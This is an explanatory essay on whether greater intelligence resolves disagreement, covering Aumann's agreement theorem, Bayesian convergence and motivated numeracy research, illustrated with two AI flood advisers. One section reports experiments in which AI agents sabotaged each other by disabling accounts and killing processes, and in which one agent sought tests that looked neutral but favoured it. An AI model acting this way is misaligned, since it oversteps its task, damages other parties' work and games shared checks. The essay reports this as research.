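# Whether greater intelligence produces agreement or only more persuasive disagreement

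## What it means for intelligence to produce agreement

Intelligent people disagree about many things, and it is an open question whether they would disagree less if they were more intelligent. Philosophers have asked this about inquirers in general, economists about traders and forecasters, and psychologists about voters. Capable AI systems raise the practical question of whether machines that reason well will resolve disputes that people have failed to resolve, or will only give each side better arguments. Intelligence here means how well a reasoner performs across demanding tasks, which is usually called capability in AI models.

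Suppose a city on a tidal river asks two AI advisers whether to build a flood barrier. One recommends building it and the other recommends against it. They disagree partly about the facts. The adviser in favour thinks it 60% likely that the yearly chance of the river topping the quay has risen from one in fifty to one in ten. The adviser against thinks this only 20% likely, and thinks it more likely that the old figure still holds.

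Some of the disagreement is about values, in particular how much future residents count. Suppose both advisers expect that, without a barrier, the city will suffer 100 million euros of flood damage fifty years from now. An adviser who discounts future harm by 1% a year values that loss at about 61 million today, while one who uses 5% values it at under 9 million. A barrier costing 30 million is therefore worth building at the lower rate but not at the higher one. The choice of rate is partly factual, since it depends on how much richer the later residents will be. But it also involves a judgement, which flood data cannot settle, about whether people matter less for being born later.

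The advisers may also disagree about who should pay, which is a dispute of interest. If one works for the riverside owners and the other for taxpayers up the hill, they could agree on every probability and every moral weight and still write opposing recommendations, because each client would rather the other paid. More information need not help, and may even sharpen the quarrel by showing each side exactly what it stands to lose.

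Real disputes are seldom sorted this way. The taxpayers on the hill have a reason to hope that the flood risk is small, and that hope may bias their estimate. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one wants, and it makes a conflict of interest look like a disagreement about flood risk.

### How evidence should move an opinion

For the factual part, Bayes' rule is a standard account of how a reasoner should respond to evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability the reasoner gives a claim before taking in some evidence, and yields a posterior, the probability afterwards. The change from prior to posterior depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

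Say that this spring the water tops the quay. On a dangerous river that happens in 10% of years, on a safe one in 2%. The sceptical adviser began at 20%, so the new figure is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80) = 0.020 / 0.036, or about 56%.

The same calculation raises the other adviser's estimate from 60% to 88%. Both estimates have risen, and the gap has narrowed from 40 points to about 33. After two more such years they would be 97% and above 99%, and the council would have trouble telling them apart. This is a small example of the hopeful picture of agreement, in which people start with different estimates, see the same evidence and converge.

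Agreement depends on the advisers interpreting the evidence in the same way. Suppose the sceptic thinks a jammed sluice gate caused the high water, and a gate is as likely to jam on a safe river as on a dangerous one. Then the sceptic doesn't count the flood as evidence either way and stays at 20%, while the other adviser rises from 60% to 88%. The gap widens from 40 points to 68, although neither adviser has made an arithmetic mistake. A shared interpretation can also be wrong. If the gauge on the quay is faulty and reads high every spring, two advisers who both trust it will reach the same wrong answer.

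### Four ways a dispute can end

Convergence, the movement of separate reasoners towards the same conclusion, is thus compatible with error. The advisers may both be right about the river or both be wrong. In either case, the mayor receives two reports with the same recommendation and cannot tell which is true until somebody checks the gauge.

The advisers may instead settle. They propose a lower barrier, with the riverside owners paying two thirds, and both clients sign. Neither adviser has changed an estimate or a discount rate. In a settlement, the parties accept an arrangement although they still disagree. For many purposes that is all a city needs, but nobody can learn from it how likely the flood is.

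The remaining possibility is that the arguments improve but the disagreement remains. Each adviser comes back with a more detailed model of the tides and a stronger rebuttal of the other's. The council learns something about where the weak points are, but is no closer to a decision. If greater intelligence mostly has this effect, hiring more intelligent advisers would give the council longer reports without helping it decide.

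### Language models and AI agents

The advisers in the example are language models, and how developers train them affects how much their agreement is worth. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns a broad range of information and patterns. In post-training, developers refine the model, and may do so by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The rewards may be based on human preferences or on a check of the answer, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right.

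That last distinction matches the parts of the flood dispute fairly well. A checker can reward a model for discounting correctly but not for choosing the correct discount rate, if there is one, so on questions of value the model's training has to rely on what people prefer or what its developers decide.

Models also learn from overlapping parts of the internet, and some developers train one model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation. Two models with this shared background may have correlated errors, meaning they make mistakes on the same questions and in the same direction. When they do, the second model's opinion adds less than it seems to.

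An AI agent is a model set to pursue a task over many steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs to consult a person. A chatbot answers a question about expenses, whereas an agent reads the receipts, files the claim and responds if it is rejected. Agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents, so one agent's output often becomes another's input.

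Groups of agents can produce most of the outcomes in the flood example. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The experimenters gave all four agents facts that favoured the worse option, and gave individual agents other facts that favoured the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority in about 85% of the groups running a model called Mythos 5, and in 17% to 36% of the groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the groups that chose wrongly had failed to pool what they knew. An observer who saw only the vote could have mistaken their shared error for a considered judgment.

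Agents that run on the same model also tend to do the same thing without discussing it. In one of Anthropic's trials, 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name for their own working copies of the code. This kind of agreement is harmless when agents are choosing a name, but it would be less so if they were estimating flood risk.

In another experiment, three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, so their goals were incompatible, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon sabotaged one another, disabling accounts and writing scripts to kill competing processes. The agents reached a truce in 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, while in most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a speed contest between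 the three languages, and the losers gave way. This settled the conflict, although their instructions remained as incompatible as before. However, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win.

Anthropic concludes that stronger intelligence does not naturally bring coordination. This is partly at odds with its own results, in which Mythos 5 did best at both pooling facts and making peace. But the conclusion has some support, because models of the Mythos class often locked their rivals out before negotiating. Every agent in a given fight was also a copy of the same model, so the truces may be partly due to the agents' similarity, and agents from rival companies might find it harder to make peace.

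### Several advisers at once

These questions now also arise outside the laboratory. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot. With smaller products included, the shares add up to 116%, so if about half of adults use chatbots, the average user uses more than two.

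PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* describes people who use different models for different tasks, rather than asking several models the same question. The search company Perplexity now sells that comparison as a feature called Model Council, which sends one query to three models. A further model then combines the replies and marks where they agree and diverge, as CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* explains. The launch text on Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity* promises a "higher-confidence answer". Whether that confidence is justified depends on how often the three models are wrong together.

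AI agents in companies increasingly do work that people have little time to follow. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Such a company would probably have to let agents review one another's work, and agents would then resolve many disagreements that no person ever hears about.

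Agents have begun to bargain for people as well. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees haggled over the employees' own belongings without human intervention and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In some versions of the market, some people had a weaker model acting for them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The people with the weaker model did not notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. The participants were volunteers from a single company trading things they wanted to be rid of, so this was a very friendly market, but the result is a reason not to treat contentment as a sign of a fair settlement. In a sequel with books, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the choice of model again affected the outcome more than the instructions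 did.

The rules for such dealings are still unwritten. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* cites a Financial Times story that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while honouring a fair outcome, and that it is considering how an agent should judge another AI system's reliability without becoming ever more suspicious.

### Three views

When the online magazine Edge asked its contributors for their "last question", the physicist Frank Tipler asked, "Can rational beings such as Bayesian robots, humans, super-intelligent AIs ever reach agreement?" A Bayesian robot is a reasoner that changes its opinions only by the rule set out above. Another entry in Edge's *The Last Question* was whether the behaviour of a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, would depend mostly on its reasoning about other such AIs, which is more a question of strategy than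 of truth.

On one view, able and honest reasoners come to agree. If they keep disagreeing, someone lacks information, has made a mistake or is not being candid, and greater intelligence helps with at least the first two. Economists and decision theorists often hold this view, and Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem supports it by ruling out lasting disagreement under strict conditions.

Many psychologists who study political belief are less hopeful that intelligence produces agreement. They think people use much of their reasoning to defend what they already believe or want, so greater intelligence helps them defend whichever side they started on.

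Game theorists, and political philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, tend to expect capable agents to see that conflict is damaging and to make bargains and form coalitions, while their beliefs and aims stay much the same.

A person can hold more than one of these views, such as the first about tides and the third about taxes. The views differ on what would happen if the city replaced its two advisers with far more capable ones working for the same clients. On the first view, the estimates of 20% and 60% should move closer together. On the second, they should stay apart or move further apart, and the reports should be better written. On the third, the council should soon receive a joint proposal for sharing the cost, and might never learn what either adviser thought about the river.

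## The case that able and honest reasoners converge

The main support for the first view is a theorem about perfect reasoners. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start with the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge (each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on), those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different information. The proof takes one paragraph, and Aumann wrote that he published it "with some diffidence" because the mathematics was trivial.

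The theorem rests on the idea that another person's opinion is evidence. In Aumann's example, two people have a coin of unknown bias. They start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one sees heads and the other tails, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second puts it at 1/3. They tell each other only these numbers. Each can infer the other's toss from the other's number, so both now know that the tosses were one head and one tail, and both change their estimate to 1/2.

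Agreement is harder when neither person knows how many times the other has tossed the coin. Three heads and a tail lead to the same estimate as a single head, 2/3, so a person who hears that estimate can't tell whether it rests on one toss or four, and may be inclined to trust their own tosses more. Each will still revise somewhat, announce a new estimate, and learn something from the other's revision. The theorem implies that this continues until the estimates match.

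On this view, the flood adviser that puts the danger at 60% should treat the sceptic's estimate of 20% as evidence, much like a reading from a gauge upstream, because the sceptic presumably has reasons, which the estimate summarises.

### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem concerns two people, a set of possible states of the world, and an event that occurs in some of those states. It has three conditions:

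1. Both people have the same prior over the possible states.
2. Each receives some private information and updates on it by Bayes' rule.
3. Their posteriors for the event are common knowledge.

If all three hold, the posteriors are equal.

Two people have a common prior if they would hold the same probabilities given the same information. Their present opinions can still differ, but only because they have learned different things. The earlier example took the flood advisers' 20% and 60% as starting points, but under a common prior those figures would have to come from older evidence that one adviser had and the other lacked. Aumann credits the game theorist John Harsanyi with the argument for this assumption, that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Critics attack this condition more than any other.

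Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. People who trust each other can make their estimates common knowledge by stating them face to face. The theorem fails if each only knows the other's estimate, which is a much weaker condition.

Each person must also know what the other might have learned, because otherwise they couldn't interpret the other's probability. Aumann does not treat this as an extra condition, because a full description of a state of the world can include how each person gets information. The two don't need to know what the other actually learned, share any evidence, or explain their reasoning.

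### A conversation of three announcements

Under the conditions of Aumann's theorem, two people must agree once their estimates are common knowledge, but the theorem doesn't show how they get to that point. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed that they will get there if they keep telling each other their current estimates. A standard example has nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. The question is whether the true state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1, so the answer is no.

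Alice can tell only which of three groups the state belongs to: {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. Bob's groups are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. Each knows how the other's groups are drawn. Alice knows the state is 1, 2 or 3, and gives the event a probability of 1/3. Bob knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and gives it 1/2.

Each knows the other's estimate before either has spoken. Bob knows that Alice is in her first or second group, and her estimate would be 1/3 in both. Alice knows that Bob is in his first group, where his estimate is 1/2. They both know they disagree, but the disagreement is not yet common knowledge. As far as Bob knows, the state could be 4. Alice would then be in {4,5,6} and couldn't rule out that Bob was in {5,6,7,8}, where his estimate would be zero. So Bob isn't sure that Alice knows his estimate.

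Alice speaks first and says 1/3. She would have said zero if the true state were 7, 8 or 9, so her answer publicly rules out those three states. Bob had already excluded them, so his estimate does not change.

Bob says 1/2. If he had been in {5,6,7,8}, Alice's announcement would have left him with only 5 and 6, and he would have said zero. His answer therefore makes it public that the state is one of the first four. Alice already knew this, so she doesn't change her estimate either.

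Alice says 1/3 again. If she had been in {4,5,6}, Bob's answer would have left her with only state 4, and she would have said she was certain. Bob can therefore rule out state 4, which is the first new information either of them has received. He is left with 1, 2 and 3, so he moves to 1/3, and the two agree.

Neither Alice nor Bob has given a reason, and Alice has only repeated herself. Her repetition informed Bob because he could work out when she would have said something else. Liang (2022) describes a version in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* in which both announce at once, with the same result.

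The same example helps explain why the theorem holds. Let S be the smallest set of states such that it is common knowledge that the true state lies in S. At the start S contains all nine states, since a chain of "for all she knows, for all he knows" can reach any of them. Alice's groups divide S into non-overlapping pieces. If her estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q, in every piece, because otherwise someone along the chain would be unsure of it. The probability of the event given S is a weighted average of her estimates across the pieces, so it is also q. The same reasoning applied to Bob's groups shows that this probability equals his estimate too. Because Alice and Bob share a prior, they assign the event the same probability given S, so their estimates are equal.

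This argument does not apply at the start of the conversation, because Alice's estimate is 1/3 in two of her groups and zero in the third. The announcements eventually shrink S to {1,2,3}, where the argument does apply and both estimates are 1/3.

With finitely many states, the process must end, because each announcement that teaches anyone something splits a group, and only finitely many splits are possible. Liang gives an upper bound: the number of steps is less than the total number of groups the two people have, so here it is less than six.

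Rational people can take a strange route to agreement, though. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall a construction from their earlier work in which one person keeps repeating one number, the other keeps replying with a different one, and after any chosen number of rounds they suddenly agree. They also construct a dialogue in which both people announce 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4, so even apparent agreement may be temporary. Any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation, unless one person claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. An observer who has only the transcript of a stubborn quarrel therefore cannot prove that either side has reasoned badly.

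### How long agreement takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that real people fail to agree because they don't have time to exchange everything they know with everyone they meet. He tried to prove this but found the opposite. *The Complexity of Agreement* showed that if two people with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates, they will come within a distance ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) messages, except with a small probability δ.

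For ε = 0.1, meaning estimates within ten percentage points, 1/ε² is 100. If the two advisers accept a one in ten chance of not getting that close, the ceiling is 1,000 messages. Halving ε to five points raises it to 4,000. The ceiling doesn't depend on how much evidence the advisers hold, so it is the same whether each has a page of notes or a library.

An exact estimate might have endless decimals, so a single message could be arbitrarily long. Aaronson therefore gives a second procedure in which each person says only whether their estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with the current estimate of an onlooker who has heard the whole conversation but has no private information. Each message then takes two bits, and the total is still of the order of 1/ε². But the proof guarantees success only within 3,072/(δε²) messages, or about three million in the example just given, so the 100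 is better read as a scale than as a count of bits. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

The 1/ε² arises because a perfect reasoner cannot predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it could, it should already have changed. Its estimates therefore move like a random walk, and as long as the two people are ε apart, each message is likely to shift one of them by about ε. A random walk with steps of 0.1 takes roughly 100 steps to cover a distance of 1, because distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. An estimate has to stay between 0 and 1, so shifts of this size cannot continue for long. The formal proof tracks the average of the squared estimates, which rises by at least δε² with each message while the disagreement lasts and can never exceed 1.

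The same proof implies that the people in such a conversation should expect, on average, no more than 100 messages in which the reply differs by ten points or more from the estimate it answers. The prolonged disagreements that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe are therefore possible, but the parties themselves should consider them very unlikely. Aaronson measures every probability by the shared prior, so the guarantee does not help them if the world is in a state that both thought very improbable.

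For some questions, exchanging estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages, while a conversation in which the speakers deliberately add noise to what they say needs only two. When more than two people take part, each talking only to neighbours in a network, the upper limit on the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of people and to the square of the network's width.

Agreement takes so little communication because the parties need only arrive at the same estimate, which doesn't have to be right. To work out an arbitrary function of their combined data to within 0.1, they would generally have to exchange an amount of information that grows with the data. An example from Liang, restated for the river, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the quay floods if, and only if, two sluice gates are in the same position, and all four combinations of open and shut are equally likely.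 One adviser can see the upper gate and the other the lower one. Each estimates the chance of a flood at 50% whatever it sees, so the announced estimates convey no information and the conversation ends at once in agreement. If each had mentioned the position of its gate, both would have known whether the quay would flood. The groups of AI agents that chose the worse job candidate because they failed to pool their facts had a messier version of the same problem.

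The random walk also makes the ideal conversation very unlike an ordinary one. Aaronson imagines that Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice puts it at 90%. If they meet the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though it may be a little higher or lower. A real Alice would be pleased to get him to 15%. In a talk to high-school students, *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson (2015) says the closest he has seen to the ideal is two mathematicians arguing at a blackboard who, five minutes later, are still arguing but have swapped sides. More often, a good outcome is that each side concedes a point and moves towards the middle, which he compares to haggling. If the flood advisers regularly moved from 20% and 60% towards 40%, the mayor might be glad, but the advisers would be compromising rather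 than learning from each other.

### Agreement through shared evidence

Aumann's theorem requires a common prior but no shared evidence. In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had already shown that people with different priors will come to make the same forecasts if they observe the same evidence for long enough. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* and Liang both explain that even the largest gap between two people's probabilities for any future event, however complicated, shrinks to zero.

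The condition for convergence is that neither side assigns zero probability to anything the other considers possible. If only one side meets this condition, convergence is certain only according to the other side's probabilities. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes the requirement as being "not too opinionated".

An adviser who gives the dangerous river a probability of exactly zero breaks the condition. No number of floods will change that probability, because Bayes' rule updates it by multiplication, and zero times any number is zero. Two advisers can also break the condition less obviously, if one is certain that the yearly chance of high water is 10% and the other is certain that it is 2%. Both accept that any particular run of wet and dry years could happen. But over an endless record, one is sure that high water will come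 in a tenth of the years and the other in a fiftieth, so each gives zero probability to the future the other expects. Their forecasts will stay at 10% and 2% forever.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. The sceptic in the earlier example was persuaded by three high-water years in a row, which would be very unlikely even on a dangerous river. Dry years are slight evidence against danger, so an average year on such a river multiplies the odds in favour of danger by only about 1.09. At that rate, the sceptic would need some 50 years of records to reach 95% confidence. An adviser who started at one in a million would need about 160 years to reach even odds.

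The result also covers only forecasts of what people will observe, not everything they might argue about. Two advisers could come to agree on the probability of high water each year while one blamed climate change and the other the dredging of the harbour. If both causes would produce the same record, no record, however long, will tell them apart. And if both advisers ruled out the truth at the outset, they can agree on something false.

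Liang adds a result by Kartik, Lee and Suen that, under fairly general conditions, two people with different priors each expect new evidence to move the other towards their own view. With one more year of readings, the adviser at 60% should expect the sceptic's estimate to rise from 20% to about 21.2% on average, while the sceptic should expect the adviser's to fall from 60% to about 59.0%. They can't both be right, but both have a reason to pay for a better gauge. This is a more attractive basis for agreement than goodwill, because each side would take part in order to win.

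### Whether lasting disagreement is honest

People disagree openly, and for decades, with others whose intelligence they say they respect. In "Are Disagreements Honest?", the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson question whether such disagreement is honest. The passage reprinted by the economics website Econlib (2015) begins with Aumann's result that two Bayesians cannot knowingly disagree if they would believe the same thing given the same information and are fully aware of each other's opinions. Cowen and Hanson grant that Aumann's assumptions were strong, but they report that later work gets similar results from weaker ones. They think the results hold up because the underlying idea is so simple. Anyone trying to estimate the truth should realise that they might be wrong and that others may know things they do not.

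The obvious objection is that the two people have different priors. According to Aaronson, Cowen and Hanson reply that a thorough Bayesian's prior should allow for the possibility of having been the other person. Being born as oneself is then another fact that a person learns, so everything that makes two people different becomes a difference in information, which Aumann's theorem covers. Aaronson also asks what made the priors differ. If it was a choice of career, a circle of friends or a kindergarten teacher, then the two had the same prior before that influence. Traced back far enough, the difference can only be genetic, and it is hard to see why anyone should be confident of an opinion they would have reversed had their genes been different.

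If that is accepted, then when two people know that they disagree and go on disagreeing, at least one of them is probably irrational or dishonest, perhaps with themselves. A person who ignores a well-informed opponent's opinion is discarding evidence, probably because the opinion is someone else's. Aaronson cites an often-quoted survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves above their average colleague. Most of them may well have been sincere, but people who think this way will give a colleague's view less weight than Bayes' rule would.

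This argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as its grounds for ruling out other explanations. Known disagreement is impossible under the theorem's conditions, so when it occurs, at least one condition must have failed, but the theorem doesn't show which. Aumann remarked that his result might count as evidence against the common prior, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He thought the evidence inconclusive, because a person can respect a colleague's acumen and still suspect a systematic bias. Cowen and Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on the claim that rational people should share a prior. Aaronson presents their case sympathetically but rejects that claim at the end of his own paper on agreement.

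The estimates must also be common knowledge. The blog post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* points out that honest people with a common prior may rationally differ until they finish exchanging estimates. Few human arguments get that far, so dishonesty or irrationality is a more plausible charge against two experts who have debated each other for twenty years than against two strangers who have exchanged opinions once.

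Stock markets offer some support for the idea that people ignore the information in others' opinions. A theorem related to Aumann's rules out purely speculative trade between perfect reasoners with a common prior. If someone who does not need the cash offers a share at $50, the offer suggests that the seller knows something bad about it, so the buyer should no longer want it at that price. Yet stock exchanges are busy, and although some sellers do need the cash, it is hard to believe that all of them do.

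Even if Cowen and Hanson are right, their argument does not show which side of a disagreement is at fault, or oblige anyone to defer to whoever seems cleverest. Econlib's example is Winston Smith in *1984*, who reasons that O'Brien, a far more brilliant man, has already considered and rejected every idea Smith has ever had, so Smith must be the mad one. This reasoning would be sound if O'Brien were honestly seeking the truth, but O'Brien is having Smith tortured, which is evidence that O'Brien is not.

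### From perfect reasoners to better ones

People who rely on these results often suppose that if perfect reasoners never knowingly disagree, then more rational people should disagree less than others, and very intelligent machines should hardly disagree at all. In his talk, Aaronson goes some way toward this view. He suggests judging communities by how closely they approach what he calls the Aumannian ideal, and he ranks subjects by how hard they are to discuss in that way. From easiest to hardest, they are mathematics and debugging programs, correlational science, politics and aesthetics, and debates about gender and social justice.

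The ranking is believable, but the theorem does not imply it. The theorem applies only to people who fully satisfy its conditions and has no variable for intelligence or for being nearly rational, so it does not show that disagreement falls steadily as reasoners improve. Mathematicians may agree more than politicians because their questions have definite answers and accepted methods of checking them. If so, giving politicians the minds of mathematicians would not make them agree as much.

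Better reasoning can produce more disagreement, at least for a time. Aaronson notes that two people who ignored all their evidence and always answered 1/2 would agree before exchanging a word. If they learned to use the evidence, they would start to differ. Likewise, suppose two flood advisers trust the same faulty gauge. If one becomes clever enough to notice the fault, their estimates will move apart, and they will agree again only if the other can follow the explanation and believes it.

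The inference therefore needs a further premise, that more capable reasoners come closer to sharing a prior, trusting each other's honesty and knowing the basis for each other's opinions. This may be true of some reasoners and some subjects. But before Aaronson proves how quickly perfect reasoners agree, he observes that any two people will disagree about something, and that the more intelligent they are, the easier it is to find a topic they disagree on.

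## The case that intelligence makes each side argue better

People who expect intelligence to sharpen disagreement usually start from the view that reasoning is for winning arguments rather than finding the truth. On that view, people who reason better should be harder to beat, whichever side they are on. If reasoning is for finding the truth, they should instead make fewer mistakes and move closer together on questions of fact.

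### Reasoning as a tool for argument

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber defended the second account in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They use "reasoning" to mean only finding and weighing reasons, which is a small part of thinking, since people recognise faces and judge distances without it. They argue that reasoning evolved for communication. Listeners have to believe some of what they hear to learn from others, but they would be easy to exploit if they believed all of it. They therefore benefit from checking a speaker's reasons, which means speakers benefit from having good ones to offer.

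This would explain why people thinking about a question mostly produce reasons for the view they already hold, a habit psychologists call myside bias. The habit looks like a defect if reasoning is meant to find the truth, since a person seeking the truth alone would do better to look for reasons against that view. It is less of a problem for an advocate, who can leave the objections to the other side.

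The theory also predicts that people will judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. They then judged what they took to be other people's answers and explanations, but one of these was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument they had made a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

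When people think alone, more thought yields more reasons for the opinion they already hold, and clever people find more of them. In a 1991 study by the psychologist David Perkins and colleagues, people with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side of a public question but hardly any more for the other side. Researchers have found a related pattern in language models, which sometimes write out reasons for an answer already chosen.

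Mercier and Sperber are much more hopeful about groups. If people disagree but want the right answer, each can look for reasons to support one side while the others check them. Mercier and Sperber's favourite example is a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

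In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this puzzle to students. Of those working alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Moshman and Geil attributed the difference to discussion, in which groups built better arguments than most individuals had, rather than to groups copying their cleverest member.

Anyone can verify the puzzle's answer after hearing it explained, and no student had a stake in the number 4. Argument may do less good without those advantages. If everyone starts on the same side, nobody raises objections, and the argumentative theory predicts that discussion will make the group more confident and often more extreme. The theory still leaves room for intelligent people to agree. It implies that the city with two flood advisers should have them discuss the question together, since longer reports would mostly add reasons for what each already thinks.

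### Opinions as signs of loyalty

Putting opponents in the same room works less well if one of them would suffer for changing sides. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that people face this risk in many political disputes about facts. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate. But if the people around that citizen treat the opinion as a sign of loyalty, someone with the wrong one can lose friends, trust and even work. The citizen therefore has an interest in believing what the group believes. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition and considers it rational for an individual. It is bad for a democracy, which needs its citizens to agree on basic facts, but no single citizen can fix that by changing their mind.

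Kahan thinks reasoning skill deepens disagreement on very few questions. Americans do not divide by party over antibiotics or the health risks of mobile phones, and he expects good reasoners to be right more often on such subjects. He expects the best reasoners to be the most divided on questions that have become signs of loyalty. It takes some skill to find support for one's own side in a table of data, or a flaw in a table that contradicts it.

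The rival explanation is that disputes persist because most people understand science poorly and rely on first impressions. If that were the whole problem, people who are good with numbers would be less divided than everyone else. Kahan and colleagues designed an experiment for which the two explanations predict opposite results.

### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

They showed some participants the results of an invented trial of a cream for skin rashes:

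| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who didn't. The two groups differed in size, so the participants needed to compare proportions. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who did not, so the cream did harm. The experimenters chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. Participants would conclude that the cream worked if they compared the 223 users who got better with the 75 users who got worse, or with the 107 non-users who got better.

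Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings swapped, so that the cream now helped. For the remaining participants, the rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen or risen. This table also had two versions, one in which the ban reduced crime and one in which it increased crime. Each participant saw only one of the four tables.

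The polling firm YouGov recruited the sample of 1,111 American adults in 2013. The experimenters combined each person's party and ideology into a single scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. They used nine word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. The average participant solved 3.7 of them.

Overall, 59% of people misread the table. When it was about skin cream, numeracy made a large difference and politics made none. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right. When it was about a handgun ban, only 57% of the most numerate tenth were right, and people did better when the correct answer suited their side. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people who had solved three of the numeracy problems, and at 45 points for people who had solved seven.

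Their explanation is that numerate people used their skill selectively. They accepted the tempting answer when it suited them. When it didn't, they looked harder and found the mistake, which led them to the correct answer, one that did suit them. Less numerate people had the same motive but couldn't find the mistake. The estimates fit this account. When the correct answer was welcome, being highly numerate raised a conservative's chance of answering correctly by 21 percentage points and a liberal's by 32. When it was unwelcome, the gains were 3 and 11 points, which are too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

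The numerate participants were better than the others at reading the welcome tables and no worse at reading the unwelcome ones, so in this experiment polarisation and average accuracy rose together. The central finding was also rather imprecise. The 20-point difference between the 45 and the 25 has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly have been as small as 4.

### Attempts to repeat the result

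Many other researchers have since tried the experiment. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports that, before its own test, one independent team had replicated the result, using Australian participants and the topic of climate change, while six had failed to and three had found mixed results.

Some of the failures are weak evidence. Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* had only 55 participants. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, planned for 1,600 participants but could afford only 746, most of them British. Their political table was about whether stricter entry rules reduced radicalisation among immigrants. People with egalitarian views were less likely to read it correctly when it showed that strict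 rules worked, but the numerate were neither more nor less divided than the rest. However, all the participants had first spent ten minutes researching the topic, and the sample was too small to reveal a modest effect.

Papers disagree about what Persson and colleagues found in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Stagnaro and colleagues list the outcome as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that did not find the effect. The confusion is partly over what the effect is. Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect", meaning that people misread unwelcome data, but Kahan's distinctive claim was that numerate people do so more.

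Kahan argued in defence that many of the failed replications used small samples of people who were easy to recruit and who may not resemble the American public. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people, about twice the original number, from a panel chosen at random to represent the country. They checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They tested five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. They used the same numbers in the table as Kahan.

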